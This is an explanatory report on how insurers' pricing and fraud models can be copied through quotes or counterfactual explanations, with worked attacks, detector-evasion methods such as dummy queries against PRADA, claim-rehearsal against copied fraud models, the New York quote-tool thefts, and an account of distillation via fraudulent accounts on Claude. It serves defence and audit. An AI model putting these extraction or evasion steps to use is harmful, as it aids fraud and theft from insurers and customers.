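The same algebra works for a fraud score if the model is a logistic regression, the standard GLM for yes-or-no outcomes. Each detail multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of fraud divided by the chance of honesty. If changing one detail of a claim raises its score from 0.20 to 0.50, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a factor of four. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an attacker who sees exact scores can usually recover the parameters of a model with *d* inputs from *d* + 1 random queries.

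Researchers tested their attacks on two commercial services that hosted customers' models, using models they had trained there themselves on public data. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. Copying a decision tree for credit decisions on BigML took 1,150 queries and ten and a half minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML's cheapest queries cost between 10 cents and $5 per thousand, depending on the subscription, so copying the tree cost between about 12 cents and $6. These results are ten years old and no insurer took part, but the algebra behind the attacks still applies.

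An attacker can copy a decision tree by searching instead of solving equations. The tree gives the same score to every input that reaches the same end point, so an unusual score identifies that end point. The attacker varies one detail until the score changes, then narrows down the value at which it changes. If drivers aged 20 and 52 get different scores because of a single cut-off between them, halving the gap five times finds the exact age.

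Returning only "fraud" or "honest", without a score, slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

More recent attacks are designed to get more information from each query. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an attack that uses at most 1,000 queries per model. It takes two inputs that get different answers and repeatedly halves the distance between them, which produces training examples close to the boundary where the model's answer changes. It also spreads other queries widely so that no region goes unexplored. On a dataset with 17 types of crop, the copies agreed with a logistic regression on 92% of test cases and with a decision tree on 90%. A simpler attack with the same query limit reached about 40%.

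An insurer shouldn't expect the same figures for its own models. The method is meant for continuous inputs, and its extra search steps made the copies slightly worse on average on two datasets with only categorical inputs. Many rating factors are categorical, such as make of car, job or postcode. The attack also needs the model's probabilities, and it wasn't tested on boosted-tree models or models that predict a price.

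### Explanations that give the model away

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have altered the decision. An applicant refused cover might learn that the insurer would have accepted her with one fewer claim. This is useful to her, but it also shows where the model's decision changes. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows how an attacker can use such explanations to build close copies of a model from few queries.

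Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, went further and made exact copies of tree models. Suppose an insurer pays claims of up to £4,000 at once, and larger ones only if the customer has held the policy for more than 70 weeks. Claims can be as high as £10,000 and policies as old as 100 weeks. The attack would work like this:

1. Ask about a claim in the middle of the range, £5,000 after 50 weeks. The insurer would investigate it, and the explanation is that it would have paid £4,000 at once.
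2. Split the range at £4,000 and ask about the middle of the lower part. The insurer pays, and nothing within that part would change the decision, so that part is finished.
3. Ask about the middle of the upper part, £7,000 after 50 weeks. The explanation now gives the 70-week limit.
4. Split the upper part at 70 weeks and ask one question in each half. Neither half contains another change, so the copy is complete after five queries.

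With this method, the researchers copied a random forest of 100 trees exactly in about 130 queries. Copies made by older attacks with 3,000 queries agreed with the forest on 98% to 100% of test cases. However, the data behind the forest described each person by only five details, so many of its trees repeated one another. With ten cut-offs on each of five details, a model could have 161,051 separate regions, and in the worst case the attacker would have to query every one. The theory also covers gradient-boosted trees, but the researchers didn't test the method on them.

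According to Magara and colleagues, the attack also requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker specifies, which real services seldom do. The method copies decisions rather than premiums, so it would suit an underwriting or claims model better than a tariff.

A single counterfactual can be enough to copy the decisions of a model with a straight boundary, such as a logistic regression. Suppose a fraud model flags a claim for £8,000 reported nine days late, and the nearest claim that would have passed is £5,000 reported five days late. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. Here the path spans £3,000 and four days, so the model's weights on the amount in thousands of pounds and the delay in days must be in the ratio 3 to 4. The second claim lies on the boundary, and 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 35, so the model flags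 a claim when three times the amount in thousands of pounds plus four times the delay in days exceeds 35.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this works for any number of details if the service uses a smooth distance measure, such as ordinary straight-line distance. If the service instead adds up the change in each detail, copying a model with 20 details takes up to 21 counterfactuals. Explanations with a safety margin, which stay valid after small changes to the input, double that maximum to 42 queries. The proofs assume that every detail can take any numerical value, so they don't carry over directly to postcodes or makes of car.

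Telling customers which factors mattered most seems much less risky. In Magara and colleagues' tests, an attacker who used a ranking of the most influential factors did no better overall than one who picked factors at random. One explanation method also returned ranges of values, which raised agreement by nearly seven percentage points on average. But the attacker could usually work out equally useful ranges from her own data, so an insurer would gain little by withholding them. The tests covered two common explanation methods, mostly in their default settings.

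### Does the copy have to make the same mistakes?

A copied model can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often its predictions are correct, or by its fidelity, which is how often they match the original's. Suppose a fraud model judges 90 of 100 claims correctly. A copy that also judges 90 correctly, but makes its ten mistakes on different claims, agrees with the original on only 80.

A new insurer that wants a workable tariff needs accuracy, while fraudsters and rivals need fidelity. A fraudster wants to know which false claims this particular insurer would pay, and a copy that corrected the original's mistakes would hide those claims. A rival that wants to undercut the insurer has to know its actual price, even where that price is wrong.

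For attacks that aim at accuracy, having realistic examples may matter more than how the attacker chooses queries, as Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They estimated that a randomly generated input had a 0.00001% chance of resembling the small photographs used to train one type of model, so most answers to random queries reveal little about how the model treats real pictures.

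They also compared the cost of an attack with the cost of having people label all 60,000 photographs in that collection, which would be about $2,400. An attack that used 20 million invented pictures would be cheaper only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent. With 3,000 realistic pictures, the attacker could pay up to 80 cents per query. They conclude that the practical threat of model extraction is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's. They didn't study high-fidelity copying.

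In insurance, the quote form lists the possible answers, so inventing a plausible driver is easy. Knowing which combinations of answers are common is harder, and a rival with its own customer records has a clear advantage over an outsider. But the argument about cost is weaker for tariffs than for photographs. In the rating cell with 200 policy-years, the insurer learned what those drivers cost by paying 20 claims of £4,000 each, or £80,000 in total. A rival can get a price based on that experience with one free quote.

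### Who gets to see the answers?

Anyone can request a quote, and the premium is usually exact to the pound. A claimant can only guess at her fraud score from how the insurer responds, and a delay may just mean that the handler is busy. Each query to a fraud model also requires a policy and a claim, and an unsuccessful claim may lead to an investigation.

These differences make a full copy of a fraud model unrealistic for most outsiders. If hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by 100, a model with just 21 numbers would take 2,100 claims to copy. A ring that filed 250 a year would need more than eight years, and the insurer would probably retrain the model several times before the ring finished. A ring could still learn limited facts, such as roughly how large a claim can be before the insurer asks for more documents. An employee who can look up scores, or a software supplier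 with a test version of the model, could learn far more.

In the United States, someone who wants to copy a tariff may not need quotes. Motor and home insurers generally have to file their rates with state regulators, and many of these filings are open to the public. A filing can contain the base premiums, the tables of multipliers and the rules for combining them, which would be all 21 numbers in the example above.

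Insurers can often ask the regulator to keep parts of a filing confidential as trade secrets, including the details of complex models. A filing might give a multiplier for each band of an outside vendor's score, but not the formula that puts a driver in a band. If the multipliers run from 0.8 to 1.6, somebody who doesn't know a driver's band could be wrong about the premium by a factor of two. Fraud models are normally missing from filings because they don't set rates.

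Quotes can fill some of these gaps. If the filed multipliers give £500 before the vendor's score is applied and the insurer quotes £600, the multiplier for the driver's score band is 1.2. But an invented driver has no credit or claims history for the vendor to score, so an attacker would need real people's details. The criminals who attacked online quote tools in New York wanted personal data, which can be sold, rather than the tariffs.

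### What is a copied tariff worth?

A rival could copy a tariff and charge every driver £20 less, but it would also copy the insurer's mistakes. If a broker's false records have lowered the premium in one cell from £480 to £400, the rival would offer £380 to drivers who ought to pay £480.

The copy is worth more to a rival that also has better information. Suppose the insurer charges all 100 drivers in a cell £480, which covers an average of £400 in claims and £80 for expenses and profit. The rival has telematics data that lets it tell the careful drivers from the others:

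| | Careful drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 |
| Expected claims per driver | £300 | £500 |
| Premium needed, including the £80 | £380 | £580 |
| Insurer's premium | £480 | £480 |
| Rival's premium | £440 | No offer |

If all the careful drivers switch, the insurer collects £24,000 from the remaining 50 but needs £29,000, so it is £5,000 short. This is adverse selection, in which the customers who stay cost more than they pay. The insurer can raise the premium to £580, but only after it notices the loss, and some of the remaining drivers may then leave too.

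Most of this damage comes from the rival's telematics data, not the copy. Without knowing the insurer's prices, the rival could have charged £380 and won the same customers. Knowing the insurer's price lets it charge £440, which brings in an extra £3,000 a year from these 50 drivers. The rival could find the price for one cell with a single quote. A copy becomes useful when the rival wants to search all 400 cells, or several million, for drivers the insurer overcharges.

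### Rehearsing a false claim

A fraudster would mainly use a copied model to test false claims before submitting them. Pang and Li (2025) automated this kind of testing in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*. They trained fraud models on public insurance records, then trained a second system to invent records that the models would accept. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against both a boosted-tree model and a neural network. It required access to the models' outputs, but not to their training data or internal details.

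The study's conditions were very different from those in a real claims department. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and although the paper's title refers to medical insurance, the fields include incident severity and the size of the vehicle claim, so the data looks more like motor insurance. The models were not especially good either. The boosted trees were correct about 82% of the time, and the neural network had an F1 score of 0.42, where 1 means catching every fraud with no false alarms.

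Random changes to the records also cut the boosted trees' accuracy from 81% to 7% when the attack kept only the changes that made the model do worse. Pang and Li tested no defences, and their invented claims existed only as rows of numbers. A real claimant would need a policy, an accident and matching invoices. She would also need the model's outputs, which insurers seldom disclose to claimants, so she would first have to build a good copy of the model or find an employee willing to look up scores.

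### Shoppers, comparison sites and auditors

Most people who query a pricing model want insurance. A driver may ask for one quote with a garage and one without, or compare two cars, and these queries look like the first few steps of copying a tariff. Comparison sites multiply such queries by asking several insurers about each customer. In Italy, 54% of people who bought car or motorcycle insurance in 2022 consulted such a site, according to figures cited by Rondina and colleagues. Insurers therefore answer many queries from people who will never buy from them.

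Researchers also use quotes to check whether prices are fair. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) submitted about 2,000 invented driver profiles to a comparison site in 2020 and collected quotes from nine companies, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They found that gender and birthplace directly affected prices, despite rules against their use. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Quotes from one company's own website confirmed the effect, so the comparison site alone could not explain it.

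Rondina and colleagues repeated the audit in 2024 and found that birthplace still affected prices. The cheapest quote for a driver born in Morocco was typically €125 higher than for a matching driver born in Milan.

These audits vary one detail at a time and compare the prices, much as an attacker would to copy a tariff. The 2024 team spread its automated queries over many internet addresses, but the comparison site still blocked them. The team had to collect some of the quotes by hand and dropped several groups from the original audit, including 18-year-olds and people living in Rome.

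## Do rate limits and query monitoring prevent copying?

Blocking automated queries didn't stop the Italian researchers, and it may not stop someone trying to copy an insurer's model. The insurer can also slow copiers down, try to identify them, make their quotes less precise or sue them, but it still has to give prompt, accurate quotes to everyone else.

### Twenty quotes a day

A rate limit caps the queries that one user, device or address may make in a given time. In a common version, called the token bucket, each account holds up to, say, 20 tokens, and each quote uses one. The system adds a token every 72 minutes, or 20 a day, up to the maximum. A driver who starts with 20 tokens and compares eight versions of her policy in ten minutes still has 12 left. A bot that requests 1,000 quotes gets 20 at once and then waits 72 minutes for each of the others.

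Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,485 queries to copy a logistic regression on Amazon's service. At 20 queries a day per account, that would take one account 75 days or 75 accounts one day, or slightly less if the buckets start full. The protection therefore depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. If the insurer asks only for an email address, 75 accounts cost almost nothing. If it sends a code to a phone number and accepts each number only once, 75 accounts cost £75 at £1 per number. Checking identity documents would be a much bigger obstacle, but many honest shoppers would go elsewhere rather than photograph a passport to get a price.

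This limit gives a simple tariff very little protection. In the earlier example, 21 quotes reveal every multiplier, and one account could collect them in 72 minutes. The 7,680 quotes in the Italian audit would have taken 28 accounts only two weeks.

The insurer also has to decide whose queries to count together. Students in a hall of residence may share one internet address, and a comparison site may send thousands of customers' requests from a few addresses. If the insurer exempts the comparison site, a copier can send queries through it. The insurer could instead require the site to limit each visitor's queries, or to pass on an identifier for each visitor so that the insurer can limit them itself.

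### Finding 1,000 hostile sessions in a million

Suppose an insurer's website has 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would raise 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in twelve would be correct. Checking every alert for five minutes would take about 900 hours a month. If the insurer instead blocked every flagged session automatically, and one in twenty of the wrongly blocked shoppers would have bought a £480 policy, it would lose about £240,000 in premiums each month.

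Catching more of the hostile sessions would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, only one alert in eleven would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would leave 999 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be correct. The insurer can also respond more gently, for example by showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for bots. This takes an honest customer a few seconds, though some bots can pass.

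The detector still misses 100 hostile sessions, and one quote from each could be more than enough to copy the tariff with 21 unknowns. Looking for links between sessions may work better than judging each one separately. If one group runs all 1,000 hostile sessions from the same few devices, a single correct alert could lead the insurer to most of the others.

### The New York quote-tool thefts

In 2020 and 2021, criminals sent huge numbers of queries to American motor insurers' quote tools to steal driving-licence numbers rather than to copy pricing models. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million From Car Insurance Companies* (2025) explains that many of the tools had a "pre-fill" function. After a visitor entered a name and date of birth, for example, the tool filled in the rest of the form with information the insurer had bought from data brokers, which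 could include the licence numbers of that person and of other drivers in the household. The criminals used some of the numbers to make fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

Two insurers reported attacks to the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) in late December 2020 and early January 2021. They had noticed an unusually high number of abandoned quotes, according to the alert quoted by Dissent (2021) in *Despite an alert from NYS DFS*. The attackers took the licence number as soon as the premium appeared, then abandoned the quote. DFS warned about a dozen companies in January, and six more insurers then reported attacks, two of which had failed.

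Other insurers took much longer to notice:

| Quote tool | Time before the insurer noticed | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Root, public website | 8 days | 73,238 |
| State Auto | 20 days | Over 100,000 New Yorkers |
| Metromile | 2 months | About 90,000 New Yorkers |
| National General, public websites | Over 2 months | Nearly 12,000 |
| National General, agents' tool | 3 to 4 months | Over 187,000 |
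| Travelers, agents' portal | Over 7 months | About 4,000 New Yorkers |

A marketing employee at Root spotted the attack because the company couldn't tell where many of its new visitors had come from, according to Data Protection Report. The security team added a CAPTCHA and blocked automated traffic that day, and Root switched off pre-fill the next day. The Attorney General alleged that Root had no rate limit to stop repeated automated use of its quote tool. Root paid $975,000 without admitting or denying her findings.

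State Auto lacked common tools that detect excessive requests from one user, or requests by the same user from several internet addresses. Hagerty noticed unusual activity but did not immediately recognise it as an attack on personal data. Noblr did not monitor its traffic in real time, which made it hard to tell criminals from customers. *Attorney General James Secures $500,000 from Auto Insurance Company Over Data Breach* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the official finding that Noblr's tool accepted New Yorkers' details even though the company sold no insurance in New York. About 80,000 New Yorkers had their data exposed, and a simple rule rejecting New York applications might have prevented much of this exposure.

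Bailey (2025) reported in *N.Y. AG files complaint in Allstate data breach* that bots harvested licence numbers from National General's public websites, which showed them in full. In her complaint, the Attorney General linked the late detection to a lack of tools for blocking bots and monitoring traffic (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The later attack on the agents' tool began around October 2020, and the company did not detect it until late January, according to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Sues Insurance Companies Over Multiple Data Breaches*. Allstate, which bought National General in 2021, said it had resolved the problem years ago and promptly notified regulators.

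The Travelers attack lasted longest but exposed relatively few New Yorkers. According to the official account, reproduced in *Attorney General James and DFS Superintendent Harris Secure $11.3 Million* (Dissent, 2024), attackers used agents' stolen login details on a portal that required only a password, and Travelers learned of the attack from its pre-fill data supplier. The valid logins and modest volume probably made the attackers harder to notice, and someone patiently copying a model could also have both.

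### Controls and penalties

In its February 2021 alert, DFS told insurers with instant-quote websites to check for spikes in quote requests and search their server logs for unauthorised access. It also recommended blocking suspicious internet addresses and considering a limit on quotes per session, according to the law firm Hunton. Six weeks later, DFS urged companies to disable pre-fill on public websites, add CAPTCHAs, and install web application firewalls, which filter malicious requests. For agents' portals, it advised limiting login attempts and using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The consultancy Treliant notes that criminals were also buying policies with stolen cards to see policyholders' data, so DFS suggested waiting for a payment to clear before giving access.

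The attacks continued after the warnings. The theft at American Family lasted until 19 March, a month after the first general alert, and the theft at State Auto began on 11 March. Alfa noticed abnormally high activity on the day a vendor warned it and shut down its quote system at once. It notified 5,350 people, while American Family notified 283,734. Alfa's quick response probably helped, but the companies also differed in size and in what their tools exposed.

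In October 2025 New York's Attorney General secured $14.2 million from eight insurers for failing to protect the data of more than 825,000 New Yorkers. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) secured over $19 million from the same companies for breaches of its cybersecurity rules, according to its *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million From Auto Insurance Companies* (2025). State Auto agreed to pay $2 million to the Attorney General and $2.5 million to DFS. The Attorney General's settlements also require the companies to log activity and set up alerts for anything suspicious.

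These were thefts of personal data, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that anyone copied a pricing model. The accounts do show that outsiders could query some quote tools on a large scale for weeks before the insurer noticed. Copying a model would take far fewer queries, so an alarm set to detect the thieves could easily miss it. The State Auto thieves exposed the data of about 5,000 people a day on average, while someone who spread 1,485 quotes over the same 20 days would request about 74 a day.

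The most direct remedy in New York, disabling autofill, would not prevent copying either. It would temporarily solve the problem of exposed licence numbers for many quote tools, according to Locke Lord's *NYDFS Alerts Insurance Industry on Cyber Threats to Auto Quote Functions* (2021). But an insurer can't sell insurance without quoting a premium, which is the output someone needs to copy the pricing model.

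### Sixteen million exchanges from 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on its Claude models' answers. AI companies also use this technique, called distillation, legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges spread over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

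That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Even with a limit of 20 a day, the accounts could have completed them in 34 days. According to Anthropic, services that resell access to AI models ran the accounts in large networks, one of which managed more than 20,000 at once. That network mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

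Anthropic found the campaigns partly by comparing accounts. Some had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign when it was already under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Fortune (2026) reported the disclosure as an allegation. Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, so it had an interest in presenting the copying as serious. Its count of accounts on its own service is probably more reliable than its conclusions about who controlled them, and the count matters more here.

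Insurers can't assume that their attackers would be as visible. A language model can answer an almost unlimited range of questions, so copying even part of its ability takes many exchanges. Copying a tariff can take far fewer, because it returns one number for a short list of details. If each of 24,000 accounts requested a single quote, they could collect all 400 prices in the earlier example 60 times. Anthropic could also look for repetitive requests aimed at one narrow ability, whereas a copier's quote requests for invented drivers may look much like those of ordinary customers.

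### Can the pattern of queries reveal a copier?

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that records the distance between each new query from a user and that user's closest earlier query. Normally these distances should form a bell curve. If an attacker builds her queries by making small, regular changes to a few starting examples, the curve becomes distorted and the detector raises an alarm.

A simple way to measure the distance between two quote requests is to count the answers that differ. Someone copying the tariff one multiplier at a time sends 21 requests, each one answer away from an earlier one, while requests from unrelated customers would usually differ in several answers. But a shopper who compares a garage with street parking also changes one answer, so the insurer needs a fairly long series before the pattern suggests copying. The attacker can avoid this pattern by requesting quotes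 for more varied drivers, since she can calculate the multipliers without changing one answer at a time.

*PRADA* reports that attackers could evade its detector by adding dummy queries that made the distances between queries look normal. An attack on a model that recognises traffic signs needed 41,160 dummies for 6,680 useful queries, or about six for every useful one. A detector can therefore slow copying even when attackers evade it. At the same ratio, an attack with 1,485 queries would grow to about 10,600 and take 532 account-days instead of 75. The 21-quote attack would grow to about 150, which one account could finish in about a week.

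Later attacks evaded PRADA without dummy queries. *ES Attack* (2020) generated artificial images to copy image classifiers, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images tested. The researchers also found PRADA too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA works against attacks that combine original examples with altered versions of them, but misses several that use other kinds of images. These experiments don't give a detection rate for insurance quotes. Any such detector also depends on a good description of honest behaviour, and an insurer would have to build separate descriptions for shoppers, brokers and comparison sites.

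### Blurring the answer

An insurer can also make each answer less informative by rounding premiums to the nearest £10. This gives little protection, because the attacker can again start from a driver with a very high premium. Rounding adds at most £5 to an honest customer's premium, and identical drivers still get the same premium.

Rounding did little to prevent copying in *ES Attack* either. It reduced the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point on three image collections and raised it from 92% to 97% on a fourth. Returning only the highest-scoring categories lowered one copy's accuracy from 81% to 70% but made two others more accurate.

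Adding random noise to premiums would hide more at first. Suppose the noise typically changes a premium by 2%, or £13 on £648. After 21 quotes, the attacker's estimate of each multiplier would typically be wrong by about 2.8%. If the insurer draws new noise every time, the attacker can repeat each quote 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the error to about 0.28%. If the insurer fixes the noise for each combination of details, repeating a quote won't help. But after collecting all 400 prices, the attacker can compare each age band with the reference band in 40 combinations of postcode and parking, which cuts the error in each age multiplier to about 0.45%.

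Adding noise to quotes would give two drivers with the same risk different prices for reasons unrelated to their expected claims. American rating laws generally prohibit unfairly discriminatory rates, and insurers that have to file their rates must normally charge what they filed. An insurer would struggle to justify the difference to a customer who asked why she paid £26 more than her neighbour. If it generated the noise from a customer's name or address, it might also unintentionally charge some ethnic groups more. Noise would make honest audits harder too, since researchers would need more quotes to find a real difference.

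It would also cost the insurer money, because customers buy more often when the error is in their favour. Suppose the intended premium is £648, but 50 shoppers see £635 and 50 see £661. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second buy, the average premium paid is £641.50, which is £6.50 below the intended price.

An insurer could instead quote false premiums only to suspected copiers. With the detector described above, though, most of the people who got them would be honest shoppers, and the insurer might have to honour some of those prices.

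An insurer can more easily reduce the precision of fraud scores because claimants don't need to see them. It could show handlers "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a score such as 0.72, although investigators would then find it harder to rank cases. Making small changes to the exact score is less useful because, as *D-ADD* points out, an attacker can discard them by keeping only the most likely answer, such as "fraud" or "honest". To mislead the attacker, the insurer would have to change some decisions, and so delay honest claims or pay false ones.

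### Puzzles and watermarks

With proof of work, a visitor's computer has to solve a small puzzle before the website returns a quote. For example, it might have to find a number that, combined with the request, produces a hash beginning with several zeros. Finding the number takes many attempts, but the website can check it by computing a single hash.

If a proof-of-work puzzle takes two seconds, a customer who wants three quotes waits six seconds, and an attacker who wants 1,485 needs about 50 minutes of computing. A one-minute puzzle would raise that to about 25 hours, but the customer would wait three minutes, or longer on an old phone. The attacker can also split the work among several computers. An insurer could reserve harder puzzles for suspicious visitors, but it would then depend on the same imperfect detector to identify them. Proof of work might deter someone who needs millions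 of queries, but it would barely hinder the copying of a simple tariff.

A watermark is a deliberate oddity in a model's answers that a copy may reproduce. It doesn't prevent copying but could help prove it afterwards. For example, an insurer might pick 20 unusual combinations of customer details and secretly raise or lower each premium by £1 at random. If a rival's prices had the same 20 oddities, the probability of them all matching by chance would be about one in a million. The insurer can easily check by requesting quotes from the rival.

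But a rival that worked out the tariff from 21 quotes might never request the marked combinations, and multiplying the factors together would not reproduce the oddities. Rounding or adding a different profit margin could hide them too. Real customers with those combinations would also pay slightly different prices. The insurer could avoid that by marking only combinations that no real customer has, but a copier who used realistic profiles would then miss them. A fraud ring's copy of a fraud model would be even harder to check, because the ring would keep the copy's answers private.

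### Contracts and trade secrets

An insurer's website terms can prohibit automated queries, or the use of its quotes to build a competing tariff. These terms are more useful against people the insurer can identify. Comparison sites, brokers and software suppliers sign contracts, and the insurer can end the relationship or sue if they break them. An anonymous visitor may be impossible to find, and may argue that she never accepted the terms.

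Even if the insurer knows who the rival is, it may find its loss difficult to prove. In the earlier telematics example, it would have to show how much of its £5,000 shortfall the rival caused by breaking the terms.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A tariff published in a rate filing would not qualify, though confidential parts of the filing might. US and EU law both generally allow people to work out a secret by studying a publicly available product, so collecting a few ordinary quotes may be lawful where no contract forbids it.

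Courts may treat large-scale automated collection differently. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot had collected tens of millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. An American appeals court held that free access to individual quotes did not settle whether taking so many misappropriated a trade secret. Someone who copied a tariff with 21 quotes would be in a stronger legal position than those defendants. Rate limits and query logs would help an insurer show that it had tried to protect its tariff, and the logs might also identify who took the quotes.

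## What can proxy-variable tests show about a tampered model?

Rate limits and query logs may reveal that somebody is copying a model, but not that somebody has tampered with it. Some insurers also test whether their prices disadvantage people of a particular race or sex. If false records raise or lower the price for one group, such a test might detect the change, although that isn't its purpose.

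### How a postcode can stand in for a group

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, on which the law restricts differences in treatment. A proxy variable is a permitted factor that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose drivers in group A cost an insurer £400 a year on average and drivers in group B cost £600, wherever they live. The insurer can't use the group in its prices, and its 700 customers live in two postcodes:

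| Postcode | Drivers in group A | Drivers in group B | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 160 | £560 |
| South | 450 | 50 | £420 |
| Both | 490 | 210 | £460 |

A model that isn't given the customer's group learns the average cost in each postcode, so it charges £560 in the north and £420 in the south, before expenses and profit. A group A driver in the north pays £160 more than the average cost for her group, because 80% of the customers in her postcode belong to group B.

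This is proxy discrimination, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give formulas that show where it comes from. *Y* is the claim cost, *X* stands for the permitted factors and *D* for the protected attribute. The most accurate price uses both:

*μ*(*x*, *d*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*]

Here that is £400 or £600, depending on the group, so it discriminates directly. Dropping *D* gives what they call the unawareness price. With a limited number of groups, it is:

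*μ*(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × P(*D* = *d* | *X* = *x*)

The last term is the chance that a customer with these factors belongs to each group. The model never calculates this chance explicitly, but the average costs are weighted by it. In the north, the average cost is 0.2 × £400 + 0.8 × £600 = £560.

The same researchers' discrimination-free price replaces that term with weights that are the same for every customer:

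*h*(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × P\*(*d*)

The most natural weights are each group's share of the whole portfolio, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022). Group B makes up 30% of the portfolio, so the price is 0.7 × £400 + 0.3 × £600 = £460 in both postcodes. The price still reflects real differences between places. If theft added £100 to every northern driver's cost, the discrimination-free price there would be £560, while the blind model would charge £660.

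In this example the insurer collects the same total either way. The totals can differ when the cost difference between the groups varies by postcode, though the insurer can choose other weights to correct this. In practice, the insurer often can't estimate *μ*(*x*, *d*), because it would need to know the group of at least some past customers.

### Testing a tariff for proxies

A simple test is to try to predict the protected attribute from the rating factors. Guessing "B" for every northern driver and "A" for every southern one is right for 610 of the 700 drivers, or 87%. Guessing "A" for everyone is right for 70%, so the postcode carries information about the group.

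A tariff can contain information about a protected attribute without using it. In an example by Lindholm and colleagues, two permitted factors have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with the protected attribute and together explain 82% of its variation. The expected claim cost depends only on the first factor, and the protected attribute adds nothing once both factors are known, so there is no proxy discrimination. A prediction test would still flag the tariff. The average price would also differ between groups, because the first factor does. Lindholm and colleagues found that this apparently harmless price failed all three of the most popular group fairness criteria in machine learning, which they called puzzling.

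The coefficient-shift test is more specific. An analyst estimates the effect of the postcode twice, first without the group in the calculation and then with it. In the first estimate, northern drivers cost £140 more than southern ones. The difference falls to zero in the second, so the postcode was only a proxy for the group.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) applied a version of this test to premiums quoted by 34 motor insurers in Illinois. The standard formula flagged none of them. Huang and Hooker's corrected formula found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift was also large enough to flag.

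The test uses a modified formula because the usual one treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same premiums. Suppose the effect of a factor is £50 in one calculation and £40 in the other, each with a standard error of £8. If the estimates were independent, the £10 difference would have a standard error of about £11 and could easily be chance. If their correlation is 0.95, the difference has a standard error of only about £2.50, a quarter of its size, and is unlikely to be chance. An insurer that compares a model before and after retraining on the same customers could make a similar mistake by treating the two sets of estimates as independent.

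Huang and Hooker also found that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes with many minority residents than in white zip codes of comparable risk. Their data describe zip codes rather than individual customers and rely on a proxy for race, so they present the results as an illustration rather than a verdict on any insurer. They also point out that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that a model is fair, since the sample may be too small, so their procedure can return pass, fail or insufficient information.

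### Guessing race from a name and an address

When an insurer doesn't know its customers' race, it can estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The formula multiplies three numbers for each racial group:

P(*r* | *s*, *f*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*f* | *r*) × P(*g* | *r*)

The first is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*. The second is the share of group *r* with first name *f*, and the third is the share of group *r* living in area *g*. Dividing each group's result by the total for all groups turns the results into probabilities.

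Suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. Her first name is shared by 2% of group B and 1% of group A, and 0.4% of group B and 0.1% of group A live in her area. Multiplying the three figures for each group gives 0.000024 for B and 0.000007 for A, so the probability that she belongs to group B is 24/31, or about 77%.

The multiplication is valid only if names and areas are independent within each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) say in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption is often implausible, partly because relatives with the same surname may live near each other. They also show that wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes price differences between them look smaller.

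Among the 700 drivers, group B pays about £527 on average under the blind tariff and group A about £431, a gap of about £95. If the method mislabels one driver in ten at random in each group, the measured gap falls to about £71.

Errors that depend on where people live can have the opposite effect. If the method labelled every northern driver B and every southern driver A, the measured gap would be £140. Xin and colleagues found that inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger in insurance data from North Carolina, where voters had stated their own race.

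### Colorado requires testing but hasn't chosen a test

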